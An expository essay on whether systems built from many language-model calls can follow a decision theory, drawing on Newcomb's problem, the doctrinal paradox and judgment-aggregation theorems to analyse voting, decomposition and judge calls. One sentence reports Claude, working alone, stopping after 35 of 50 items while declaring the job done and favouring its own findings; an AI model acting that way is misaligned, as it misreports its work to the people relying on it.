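# Group agency and the decision theory of systems built from many language-model calls

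## Model calls, multi-call systems and decision theories

A multi-call system is a program that calls a language model several times, passes text between the calls and turns their outputs into one answer or action. Many AI products work this way in 2026, including research assistants and programming tools. Philosophers of group agency study when organised collectives, such as courts and companies, have beliefs and goals of their own. Decision theorists study which option an agent should choose given its beliefs and values, and they disagree sharply about some cases. Both fields bear on whether a system of model calls can follow a decision theory that none of its calls follows.

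### A single model call

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The software around it draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the output is complete. A model call is this whole process, from one prompt to one finished output. Since the draw is usually random, the same prompt can give different outputs, so a call's disposition is a frequency. A call that recommends an offer in 97 out of 100 runs on the same prompt has a strong disposition to recommend it, but occasionally it won't.

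A call carries nothing over from earlier calls. It uses only the text in its prompt and the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its probabilities. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which developers call the Claude models is stateless by default, so a developer who wants a conversation sends the whole history with every request. Developers can also write the model's "earlier replies" themselves, and the model continues from those. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its own side for a few minutes at a time, so that developers don't have to send the text twice, but the model still has no memory apart from the text.

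### From one call to a system

Suppose a company asks a system of five model calls whether to accept a supplier's offer. The first call, the planner, receives the question and writes three subtasks: check the price, check the supplier's record, and look for problems in the contract. Three worker calls each receive the question and one subtask, and each returns its findings with a recommendation to accept or decline. The last call, the judge, receives the three recommendations and writes the answer that the company sees.

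All five calls may use the same model weights. The program makes one call a planner and another a judge by putting a role prompt, which is a standing instruction, before each call's input. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* gives a typical request for such roles, with one teammate on user experience, one on technical architecture and one as devil's advocate.

The orchestrator assigns the work and collects the outputs. In the five-call system, it is an ordinary script that runs the planner, then the workers in parallel, then the judge. A model call can also be the orchestrator. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in that role, defines an orchestrator that creates its subagents during the task, so the set of workers is not fixed in advance.

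Outputs stay in some shared memory (a script's variables, a file, a task list) until the orchestrator passes them on. This arrangement determines what information each call has. The three workers here never receive one another's drafts, and the judge receives the planner's reasons only if the script includes them.

The aggregation rule maps the workers' judgments to a single judgment of the whole system. With a judge call, the rule depends partly on the judge's role prompt and partly on how the model responds to it. A developer could instead delete the judge and have the script count votes, so that two recommendations to accept beat one to decline. This change can reverse the system's answer even though every worker stays the same.

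*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" or "harness" for everything in an agent that is fixed code, including the system prompt, as opposed to model output. The scaffold has no opinion about the supplier, but it helps determine what the system recommends.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a real system built in much the same way. A user types the command "/deep-research" and a question. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the program searches the web from several angles, cross-checks the sources, puts each claim to a vote and returns a single report without the claims that failed. The orchestrator is a script that holds the intermediate results in its own variables. Workflows of this type run dozens to hundreds of subagents, each of which can make many model calls in a row, using tools in between. In the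 five-call system, each role is a single call, which keeps the counting simple.

Developers build such systems partly because they expect them to behave differently from one long call. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes how Claude, working alone on a long job, may stop after 35 of 50 items and declare the job done, or favour its own findings when asked to judge them. The paper's remedy is to use separate calls with narrow goals. Engineers therefore already commonly give systems tendencies that a single call lacks, at least thoroughness and self-criticism. It is less obvious whether they can do the same with something as abstract as a decision theory.

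### What a decision theory is

A decision theory is a rule that picks an option, given beliefs and values. Beliefs enter as probabilities and values as utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for the agent. All the theories at issue here tell the agent to maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it in a form that leaves the point of dispute open (slightly simplified here):

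$$EU(a)=\sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\cdot U(o_j)$$

Here $a$ is an option, the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, $U$ gives their utilities, and $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)$ is the probability of outcome $o_j$ in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does $a$. Decision theories disagree about how to construct the hypothetical scenario that the arrow represents.

Causal and evidential decision theory usually recommend the same option. Studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass, and it is also evidence that the student will pass, so both theories favour studying. They can disagree only when an option is evidence for something good that it does nothing to bring about.

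### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor whose forecasts of such choices have been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

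| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Treat the choice as evidence about the prediction, and let utility equal dollars. An agent who one-boxes should then be 99% confident that the million is there, and an agent who two-boxes 99% confident that it is not:

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

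$$EU(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff, and it would still have the higher one with a much less accurate predictor. If $p$ is the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices, the two options break even when $1{,}000{,}000\,p = 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000\,p$, which gives $p = 0.5005$, barely better than a coin flip. Doubting that a predictor could be superhuman is therefore a weak reason to reject the evidential calculation, and anyone who rejects it has to object to its form.

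Causal decision theorists object to its form. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let $q$ be the probability that the million is in it. Taking only that box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$, which is 1,000 more whatever $q$ is. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent knows this advice in advance, so on this argument it should take both boxes.

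One-boxers answer that nearly all of them leave with a million, while nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave the two groups different options. Schwarz draws an analogy with people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people in economy, although flying business class did not make them rich.

### Three theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In the usual formal version, the agent imagines an outside intervention that sets the act and changes only its effects. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is not an effect of the act (both are caused by the agent's predisposition), so it stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes. But if a follower of CDT is offered a binding promise to one-box *before* the predictor makes its forecast, the agent will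 accept, because the promise would then cause the million to appear. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that CDT recommends its own replacement. Defenders of CDT can concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while holding that the act of one-boxing is itself irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, calculated using the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the act. Such an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The standard objection is the smoking lesion, a hypothetical case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. According to the objection, an agent following EDT would give up smoking even though quitting would not prevent cancer. Some evidentialists,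 following Ellery Eells, deny that EDT has this consequence. They argue that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence the act could provide, so she smokes (and, by the same reasoning, takes both boxes). Critics reply that not every agent knows herself that well.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output that gives the best results if every process running the same decision procedure returns it. Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000,000 dollars; if both defect, each gets 1,000; if only one defects, that one gets 1,001,000 and the other nothing. Followers of CDT defect and get 1,000 each. Followers of FDT cooperate, because both twins run the same procedure and so make the same choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem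 also contains a model of the agent's procedure, so FDT recommends one-boxing. The lesion in the smoking problem contains no such model, so FDT permits smoking. FDT also disagrees with EDT when both boxes are clear and the agent can see the million. The choice is then no longer evidence about what the box contains, but FDT still recommends leaving the 1,000. The theory's weakness is that the agent needs a map of everything that depends on the procedure's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct one.

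| | CDT | EDT (standard version) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Both boxes clear, million in view | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

After more than fifty years, philosophers have reached no consensus between EDT and CDT. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) attributes this partly to authors who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The dispute bears more directly on software than on human life. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas anyone with access to an AI system's code and weights can duplicate or inspect them, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out.

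### Reasoning with a theory and choosing as it prescribes

Whether a model call that takes one box has followed EDT depends on what "follow" means. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the EDT formula can be read as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice about how to picture the options, or as a procedure to carry out. An agent *reasons with* the theory if it carries out the procedure, and *conforms* to it if its choices agree with the formula, however it reaches them. This gap is familiar in human cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes a confused bettor who believes a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads but bets as if the chance were 60%.

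Conforming is the easier of the two to check from outside, but one answer is not enough. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem fits both EDT and FDT, which give different answers in the smoking lesion problem and in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A model may also one-box without following any theory, because it picked up "take one box" from its training text. Lowering the predictor's accuracy exposes this. At 50% accuracy, the evidential values are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so a call that still takes one box doesn't conform to EDT, whatever it chose at 99%.

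Checking for reasoning is harder. A call may write out an evidential calculation and then choose, but that calculation may not have produced the choice. Often there is no calculation to read. In one of Anthropic's examples, a call answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter but uses 32 output tokens (pieces of text), because the count includes deliberation that the interface leaves blank unless the developer asks for a summary. Conforming is therefore the natural place to start for a system of calls, since checking it requires only the system's answers across a range of cases.

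Suppose that the planner, the three workers and the judge each face Newcomb's problem separately, with their own role prompts, and that each takes both boxes in nearly every run. When the five-call system faces the same problem, with a predictor that forecasts the system's final answer, it might still be disposed to take only one box, just as committees of people sometimes reach verdicts that their members reject.

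## How a group can reach a judgment that its members reject

### One case, two verdicts

The standard example is a court with three judges. A plaintiff sues a defendant for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager have discussed cases of this kind since the 1980s, and in *The Many as One* (2004) they give the judges these opinions:

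| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly. Judge Y, for example, finds no contract and therefore no liability. But the court's verdict depends on what the judges vote on. Under a conclusion-based procedure, each judge decides the whole case and the court counts the verdicts, so the defendant wins by two to one. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on each issue and derives the verdict from those results. Two judges find a contract and two find a breach, so the defendant loses. The verdicts differ because a different pair of judges forms the majority on each issue, and only Judge X belongs to both pairs.

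Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. An early version, at the end of their *Unpacking the Court* (1986), concerns a convicted defendant who appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One of the three judges accepts only the complaint about the confession, another accepts only the one about the jury, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes ground by ground, it upholds the conviction, although two judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager found this result unfair, but they also saw a case for voting ground by ground, since it may help a court treat similar confessions and similar juries alike. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they recommended neither this procedure nor voting directly on the outcome for all cases. They proposed that judges who run into the paradox hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. According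 to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), legal scholars still have no clear-cut solution, and a judge sitting alone never has the problem.

### A conclusion that nobody holds

In the contract case, one judge agrees with the verdict that the premise-based procedure produces. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes a case in which no member agrees with that procedure's verdict. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right if and only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and each of them can bear the loss.

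| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three workers rejects a different premise and so opposes forgoing the pay rise, yet every premise has majority support. Pettit describes a chairperson who takes a show of hands on each premise, derives the conclusion from the majority votes and announces that the group will forgo the pay rise. No worker intends to forgo it at that moment, and the workers form the intention only afterwards, because the group has decided.

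The example needs at least three premises. Any two majorities in the same group share a member, since each contains more than half of the group, so with only two premises somebody must accept both and therefore the conclusion. Three majorities need not share a member. Grandi (2018) proves a related general result in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*. When an odd number of people vote consistently, the majority result satisfies any number of requirements that each link only two yes-or-no issues, such as "if we build the bridge, we must also build the road". If a requirement links three issues and can't be split into requirements that link fewer, as with the law of contract in the court case, some pattern of consistent votes will produce a majority result that violates it.

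The supplier decision in the five-call system can have the same form. Suppose that the company should accept the offer only if the price is fair, the supplier is reliable and the contract is sound, and that each worker call judges all three matters instead of one. If each finds a different fault, all three recommend declining. A script that takes a majority vote on each matter and derives the answer will nevertheless accept. (How often sampled calls split in this way is a matter for experiment.)

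### Decisions that accumulate

Most groups don't vote on an agreed list of premises, and they may have no shared premises to vote on, because their members often back the same policy for different reasons. Pettit argues that the paradox can still arise in these groups, as it does in courts, because a group's own earlier decisions come to serve as premises. Suppose a political party decides in March not to raise taxes, and in June to raise defence spending. In September, with borrowing ruled out, it has to decide whether to raise other spending as well.

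| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no (cut it) |
| Member B | no | no (cut it) | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member of the party has a workable budget. A pays for more defence by cutting other programmes, B pays for more of the other programmes by cutting defence, and C raises taxes to pay for both. But if the party decides each issue by majority vote, it promises to spend more on defence and on other programmes without raising taxes. This happens without any member changing their mind, and without the party ever voting on premises and conclusion together.

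The party could treat its earlier decisions as binding and refuse the extra spending in September, against the wishes of its majority. The outcome then depends on the order in which it decides the questions. If taxes and defence come up first, the party adopts A's budget. If taxes and other spending come up first, it has to cut defence, as B wants, and if the two spending questions come first, it has to raise taxes, as C wants. *Unpacking the Court* describes a similar "path-dependence" in the law, where the same case may be decided differently depending on which cases came before it.

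Pettit argues that groups with a shared purpose will face strong pressure to "collectivize reason", that is, to make their judgments consistent at the level of the group. To pursue its purpose, a group must judge what opportunities it has and which means would work. It usually does so through open discussion, which leaves a record of its judgments. Sooner or later, these past judgments will imply one answer to a new question while most members favour another. A group that lets the contradiction stand cannot act on all its judgments and still serve one purpose. It will also lose the loyalty of its members and the respect of outsiders. It could restore consistency by revoking an old decision, but if it did so every time, nobody could take its commitments seriously. So it must often let old decisions determine new ones, which amounts to a premise-based procedure spread over months or years.

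Pettit's argument is about what a group needs to be effective, and he offers no data on how often real groups meet that need. He allows that some live with a contradiction, openly or covertly. The pressure to be consistent is presumably strongest where a contradiction soon has practical consequences, as with a budget that somebody has to fund.

Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can either follow its members' votes on each question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its judgments consistent, in which case it must sometimes overrule its members. It can overrule them on a premise instead of the conclusion. The worker-owners could keep their unanimous "no" to the sacrifice and give up one of the premises, for instance by declaring that the danger is not serious.

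A group can even end up with a general policy that none of its members holds, without logical contradiction. In another example from *Unpacking the Court*, three judges with different theories of free speech consider three laws, which ban misleading advertisements, ban handing out leaflets in public places, and keep companies out of referendum campaigns. Judge A would uphold the first two laws and strike down the third. Judge B would strike down all three. Judge C would strike down only the ban on leaflets. By majority vote, the court upholds the ban on misleading advertisements and strikes down the other two laws, a combination that no judge favours. The court will decide the same cases the same way if they return, so it follows a stable rule, which Kornhauser and Sager write out in full, although the rule may not derive from any unified view of free speech. A decision theory also covers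 many cases, so this court is in one respect a closer model for a multi-call system than the contract case, which involves a single verdict.

### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps majority voting is simply a bad rule, and a cleverer one would avoid the dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no rule of a broad class can. They consider a group of at least two people who judge some connected propositions, including two separate ones, $P$ and $Q$, along with "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation. The aggregation rule here works on whole sets of judgments, one from each member, and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit ask for a rule that meets these conditions:

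- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member is rational. A rational member accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never both (consistency), and also accepts whatever follows from the propositions that he or she accepts (deductive closure).
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments. If two members swap all their opinions, the group's judgments stay the same.
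- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality (a name from their later work): the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, as each member's are.

No aggregation rule meets all four. The contract case contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many members support it, so the group must accept both or neither of two propositions with equal support. In the court, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or none.

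Suppose the court accepts that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. A contract and a breach together imply liability, so by deductive closure the court also accepts that the defendant is liable, and it contradicts itself. Suppose instead that the court accepts none of the three propositions. Since it doesn't accept "not liable", completeness requires it to accept "liable". But liability implies that there was a contract, which the court does not accept, so deductive closure fails.

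The same argument works for a larger group with an odd number of members if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so they remain tied. If the number of members is even, suppose that half accept liability and half reject it. The rule must then treat "liable" and "not liable" alike, so it can't satisfy both completeness and consistency.

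The proof does not assume majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule, and even a rule that adopts the minority's judgment. Letting the rule vary from one proposition to another does not help much if each group judgment still depends only on the votes on its own proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about rules of this kind. If the rules also respect unanimous votes, and the propositions are sufficiently interconnected, only dictatorships, in which the group copies one fixed member, always give complete and consistent results.

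### What each way out costs

A group can still escape the impossibility result by giving up one of its conditions. It can give up universal domain if its members' opinions happen to line up. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes a sufficient pattern, called unidimensional alignment, in which the members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so majority voting reproduces that person's judgments, which are consistent. Such a group therefore never reaches a set of judgments that none of its members holds. The three judges cannot form such a row. Y alone denies the contract, Z alone denies the breach, and X alone affirms liability, so each of them would have to stand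 at an end, and a row has only two ends. Deliberation may bring people closer to alignment, but it does not guarantee it.

Without anonymity, one person can decide for everyone, or a chair can step in only when the votes conflict, perhaps subject to appeal. List and Pettit compare this to the role of company directors. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) reports that in later work they object that giving some members more weight is undemocratic and wastes information that is spread across the group. The first objection has little force for model calls, but the second applies in full, because there is no point in running worker calls if the judge call ignores their findings.

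Collective rationality can give way in several places. The mildest change is to give up completeness and accept a proposition only if enough members support it. For $k$ propositions (counting each with its negation as one), the group stays consistent if it demands a majority larger than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

This rule guarantees consistency because if fewer than one member in $k$ rejects each accepted proposition, the people who reject at least one of them cannot make up the whole group. At least one member must accept them all, and because that member is consistent, so are the propositions. But the rule can leave a group unable to decide. With three propositions the threshold is more than two-thirds, which in a court of three means all three judges. The judges in the table agree unanimously on nothing, so their court would reach no verdict. A group using this rule might also accept some propositions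 without accepting what follows from them. Deriving those consequences would restore deductive closure but violate systematicity.

A group could keep completeness and tolerate contradictions, or it could accept the premises and refuse to draw the conclusion. List and Pettit find both options unattractive because such judgments can hardly guide action. For example, the court cannot both order the defendant to pay and let the defendant off.

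The remaining condition is systematicity, which the premise-based procedure violates because it treats premises and conclusions differently. List and Pettit came to regard relaxing this condition as the most attractive way out. The procedure gives every member an equal vote and, when the premises settle the conclusion, produces a complete and consistent set of judgments. But somebody has to decide which propositions are the premises, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A worker who is surer that the sacrifice is wrong than that the danger is serious would rather start from the conclusion. The procedure can also override a unanimous judgment, as in the pay case.

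Moen points out that members who care about the outcome also have a reason to misreport their views on the premises. Worker A, for example, believes that the danger is serious but that the measure would not work. If A votes "no" on the danger as well, that premise loses its majority and the group rejects the sacrifice. B and C can block it in similar ways. Moen concludes that group decisions often reflect the members' preferences after all, which weakens the case for treating the group as something more than its members. Manipulation is less of a worry when a worker call's prompt doesn't describe how the script will combine the votes, because the call then has little information it could use to manipulate the result.

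Kornhauser and Sager object instead that Pettit's preference for reasons needs its own defence, because in paradoxical cases a group can make its reasons or its outcomes coherent, but not both. They imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about quality, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa thinks the ribs are. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends vote on the premises, they make quality the criterion, judge the ribs better and go to the rib restaurant, although two of the three want the bistro. Overruling those two seems absurd, because the friends are expressing preferences, on which each has the final say. The judges in the contract case are trying to answer a question correctly, and the answer does not depend on their wishes. The case for deriving a group's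 conclusion from its premises is therefore much weaker where votes express only what the members want.

### From aggregation to group minds

The theorem is about functions that combine several sets of judgments into one, and it implies nothing about minds. Computer scientists face related problems when they merge conflicting databases or sensor readings, and few people would say that a merged database has a mind because it contains a statement that none of its sources contain.

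Pettit uses a separate argument to move from the dilemma to group minds. He holds that when a group collectivizes reason, it forms, revises and acts on its judgments as reason requires, and that any system that does this really has beliefs and intentions. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that the dilemma supports this conclusion only together with a reason to think that group-level rationality is indispensable. That reason might be explanatory, if the best theory of some social events has to refer to what groups believe and want, though such theories have serious rivals that refer only to individuals. It might instead be practical, because people who pursue a purpose together cannot succeed unless they hold the group to consistent judgments. Roth thinks Pettit's examples fit the practical version better. But people can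 be mistaken about what they are doing together, and a critic may grant that the group is rational and still explain its rationality entirely by what its members do.

Pettit sees nothing mysterious in such groups. He holds that two groups will reach the same judgments if their members have the same judgments and the same willingness to follow a given procedure. The procedure must also be the same, since the judges in the contract case can reach either verdict depending on which procedure they use.

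## How a multi-call system turns many outputs into one judgment

The judges in the contract case have already settled their opinions, and the only open question is how to combine them. A model call can give different answers when repeated, each with some frequency, and a system can sample it as many times as the developer is willing to pay for. To turn the samples into one judgment, developers mostly count votes, split the question into parts, let one call decide, or have the calls debate. Systems often combine these methods.

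### Voting over repeated samples

The simplest rule is to collect many answers to the same prompt and return the most common one. Engineers call this self-consistency, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts it among the most widely used ways to improve an already trained model's answers. The idea is that an uncertain model's wrong answers vary, so an answer that recurs often is probably right.

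Voting works only if the right answer is also the most frequent one. Otherwise it amplifies the error, as *The Majority is not always right* (2025) points out. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and the same wrong answer in 50%, a vote over a hundred samples will almost never be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly (from 0.34 to 0.37 and from 0.27 to 0.31) because voting greatly improved accuracy on a few problems. Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to help. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, none of seven weighting methods improved on a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, after correcting for the number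 of comparisons.

Since the script counts only final answers, this is a conclusion-based procedure, and it can't produce a contradiction on a single question. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, argue that expert panels that announce only a verdict merely delay the contradiction, because a later vote on their reasons or on a related policy may not fit the verdict. A system that answers each follow-up question with a fresh vote runs the same risk. So does a research tool that votes separately on each claim in a report, because every claim can pass even if no single call would accept them all.

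### Splitting the question

Decomposition is a premise-based procedure in which a script or a final model call derives a conclusion from the answers to sub-questions. In the five-call system, each worker checks a different matter, so there is only one opinion on each premise and no vote. A more cautious developer could send each sub-question to several calls and take the majority answer. If a script draws the conclusion, the conclusion always fits the premises, though every call might reject it, as the workers did in the pay case. A model call can also make a mistake when it draws the conclusion.

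*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice from language models, uses judge calls to decide narrow points, such as whether the model asked about a certain fact. Its scores are rates over those decisions. With three judges, the benchmark takes the median, so if two give 1 and the third gives 0, the result is 1. The mean would be 0.67, a value none of the judges gave. Switching to the mean would have changed the two headline scores by about 0.04 on average.

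Taking medians or means can also produce contradictions when the questions have numerical answers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must be the product of the other two. Each expert's estimates are consistent. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but the first two figures multiply to 2,756 billion. The means are inconsistent too. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another, no rule for combining estimates can meet all four of the following conditions and still give a consistent result for every set of consistent individual estimates: it treats all members alike, is neutral between any two positions that divide the group, settles each quantity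 from the judgments on that quantity alone, and keeps the same result when one more member adopts the group's own estimate. They mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application.

One of their remedies is to take the median only for the basic quantities and calculate the rest. That works well when it is clear which quantities are basic. In an economy or a climate model it often isn't, and the result depends on which ones are chosen. In a multi-call system, the planner call often makes this choice. Its output is also a random sample, so two runs on the same question may start from different premises and reach different conclusions even if every worker's dispositions stay the same.

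### One model, sampled many times

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the company should accept the supplier's offer if and only if the price is fair and the supplier is reliable. A developer puts all three questions into one prompt and samples the same model repeatedly. The frequencies here are invented for illustration:

| Fair price? | Reliable supplier? | Accept the offer? | Share of samples |
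|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 30% |
| no | yes | no | 30% |
| yes | yes | yes | 40% |

Every sample is consistent. Yet 70% of the samples call the price fair, 70% call the supplier reliable, and only 40% accept the offer. With three samples, a script that takes a majority on each question contradicts itself exactly when it draws one sample of each kind. Three different samples can arrive in six orders, so the probability is

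$$6 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.216$$

With more samples the vote shares settle near 70%, 70% and 40%, and the contradiction becomes almost certain.

| Number of samples | Question-by-question majorities contradict each other | Premise-based procedure accepts | Conclusion-based procedure accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 56.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 59.7% | 84.4% | 24.7% |
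| 101 | about 98% | over 99.9% | about 2% |

A single call accepts the offer in 40% of runs. A system built from 101 such calls accepts almost always or almost never, depending on one line of the script. The script could also treat each set of three answers as a unit and return the most common set. With enough samples, that set is yes-yes-yes, even though 60% of the samples reject the offer. Dietrich and List call this the global plurality rule. It is always consistent because it returns a set that some member submitted. Their theorem doesn't apply to it because its answer to one question depends on the answers to the others.

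Sending the three questions to three separate calls would be worse. If the frequencies stayed at 70%, 70% and 40%, the answers would contradict each other in about half of all runs, even without a vote, because the third answer would not depend on the other two.

The illustration is an instance of a general result by List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*. Let $p_{PQ}$ be the probability that a voter accepts both premises, and let $p_{P\bar{Q}}$ and $p_{\bar{P}Q}$ be the probabilities that a voter accepts only the first or only the second. As the group grows, the probability that its majorities contradict each other approaches 1 if

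$$p_{PQ}+p_{P\bar{Q}}>\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p_{PQ}+p_{\bar{P}Q}>\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p_{PQ}<\tfrac{1}{2}$$

and approaches 0 if at least one of these inequalities points the other way. In the supplier example the three sums are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. Close to the boundary, small differences matter a great deal in large groups and hardly at all in small ones. List compares voters who accept both premises with probability 0.49 and voters who do so with probability 0.51, with a 0.2 chance of accepting only the first premise and the same for the second. With three voters, the risk of contradiction is about 12% in both cases. With 1,501 voters, it is 78% in the first case and 22% in the second.

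List's result fits a self-consistency vote better than it fits any court. It assumes that all voters have the same probabilities and vote independently, and both assumptions are idealisations for people. They hold almost by construction for repeated samples from one model on one prompt, because the weights and the prompt fix the probabilities and the software draws each sample afresh.

### Many votes, little evidence

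Samples can be independent in this sense and still be poor evidence for the truth, since a flaw in the model affects them all. Using different models only partly solves this, because their errors are also correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. At that level, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families is equivalent to just over two independent votes.

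List's results also compare the accuracy of the two procedures. Suppose both premises are true, and each voter judges each premise correctly with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.71 (the square root of one half), independently for the two premises. A large group will then almost surely reach the right conclusion if it votes on the premises, but the wrong one if it votes on the conclusion directly, because each voter is less than 50% likely to accept both premises. A voter who is right 65% of the time on each premise, for example, accepts both only 42% of the time. If at least one premise is false, both procedures find the right answer as the group grows, and the conclusion-based one is at least as reliable in smaller groups. A developer who mostly fears accepting a bad offer therefore has some reason to use the conclusion-based procedure.

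These accuracy results weaken if a voter's errors on the two premises are positively correlated. That seems likely when one call writes both answers, since a favourable remark about the supplier early in the output can influence everything after it. List notes that strong positive dependence makes the paradox much rarer. In the supplier example the dependence is negative, because a sample that approves the price is less likely than average to approve the supplier.

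### A judge that decides alone

A system can also have one call, the judge, read the other calls' outputs and write the answer. This rule violates anonymity, so List and Pettit's impossibility theorem does not apply to it. The answer is as consistent as a single output of the judge. The judge can use the other calls' reasons as well as their votes. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) cites experiments in which a model that summarised the reasons did better than a majority vote on the answers alone.

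The drawback is that nobody has written down the aggregation rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examined models that had to make a recommendation for a group and could choose how to combine the members' preferences. Models that could apply a given rule equally well produced different group outcomes when they chose the rule themselves. Outcomes also changed between runs on the same preferences and when those preferences were reworded. A developer who wants the system to follow one stable rule should probably put that rule in the script.

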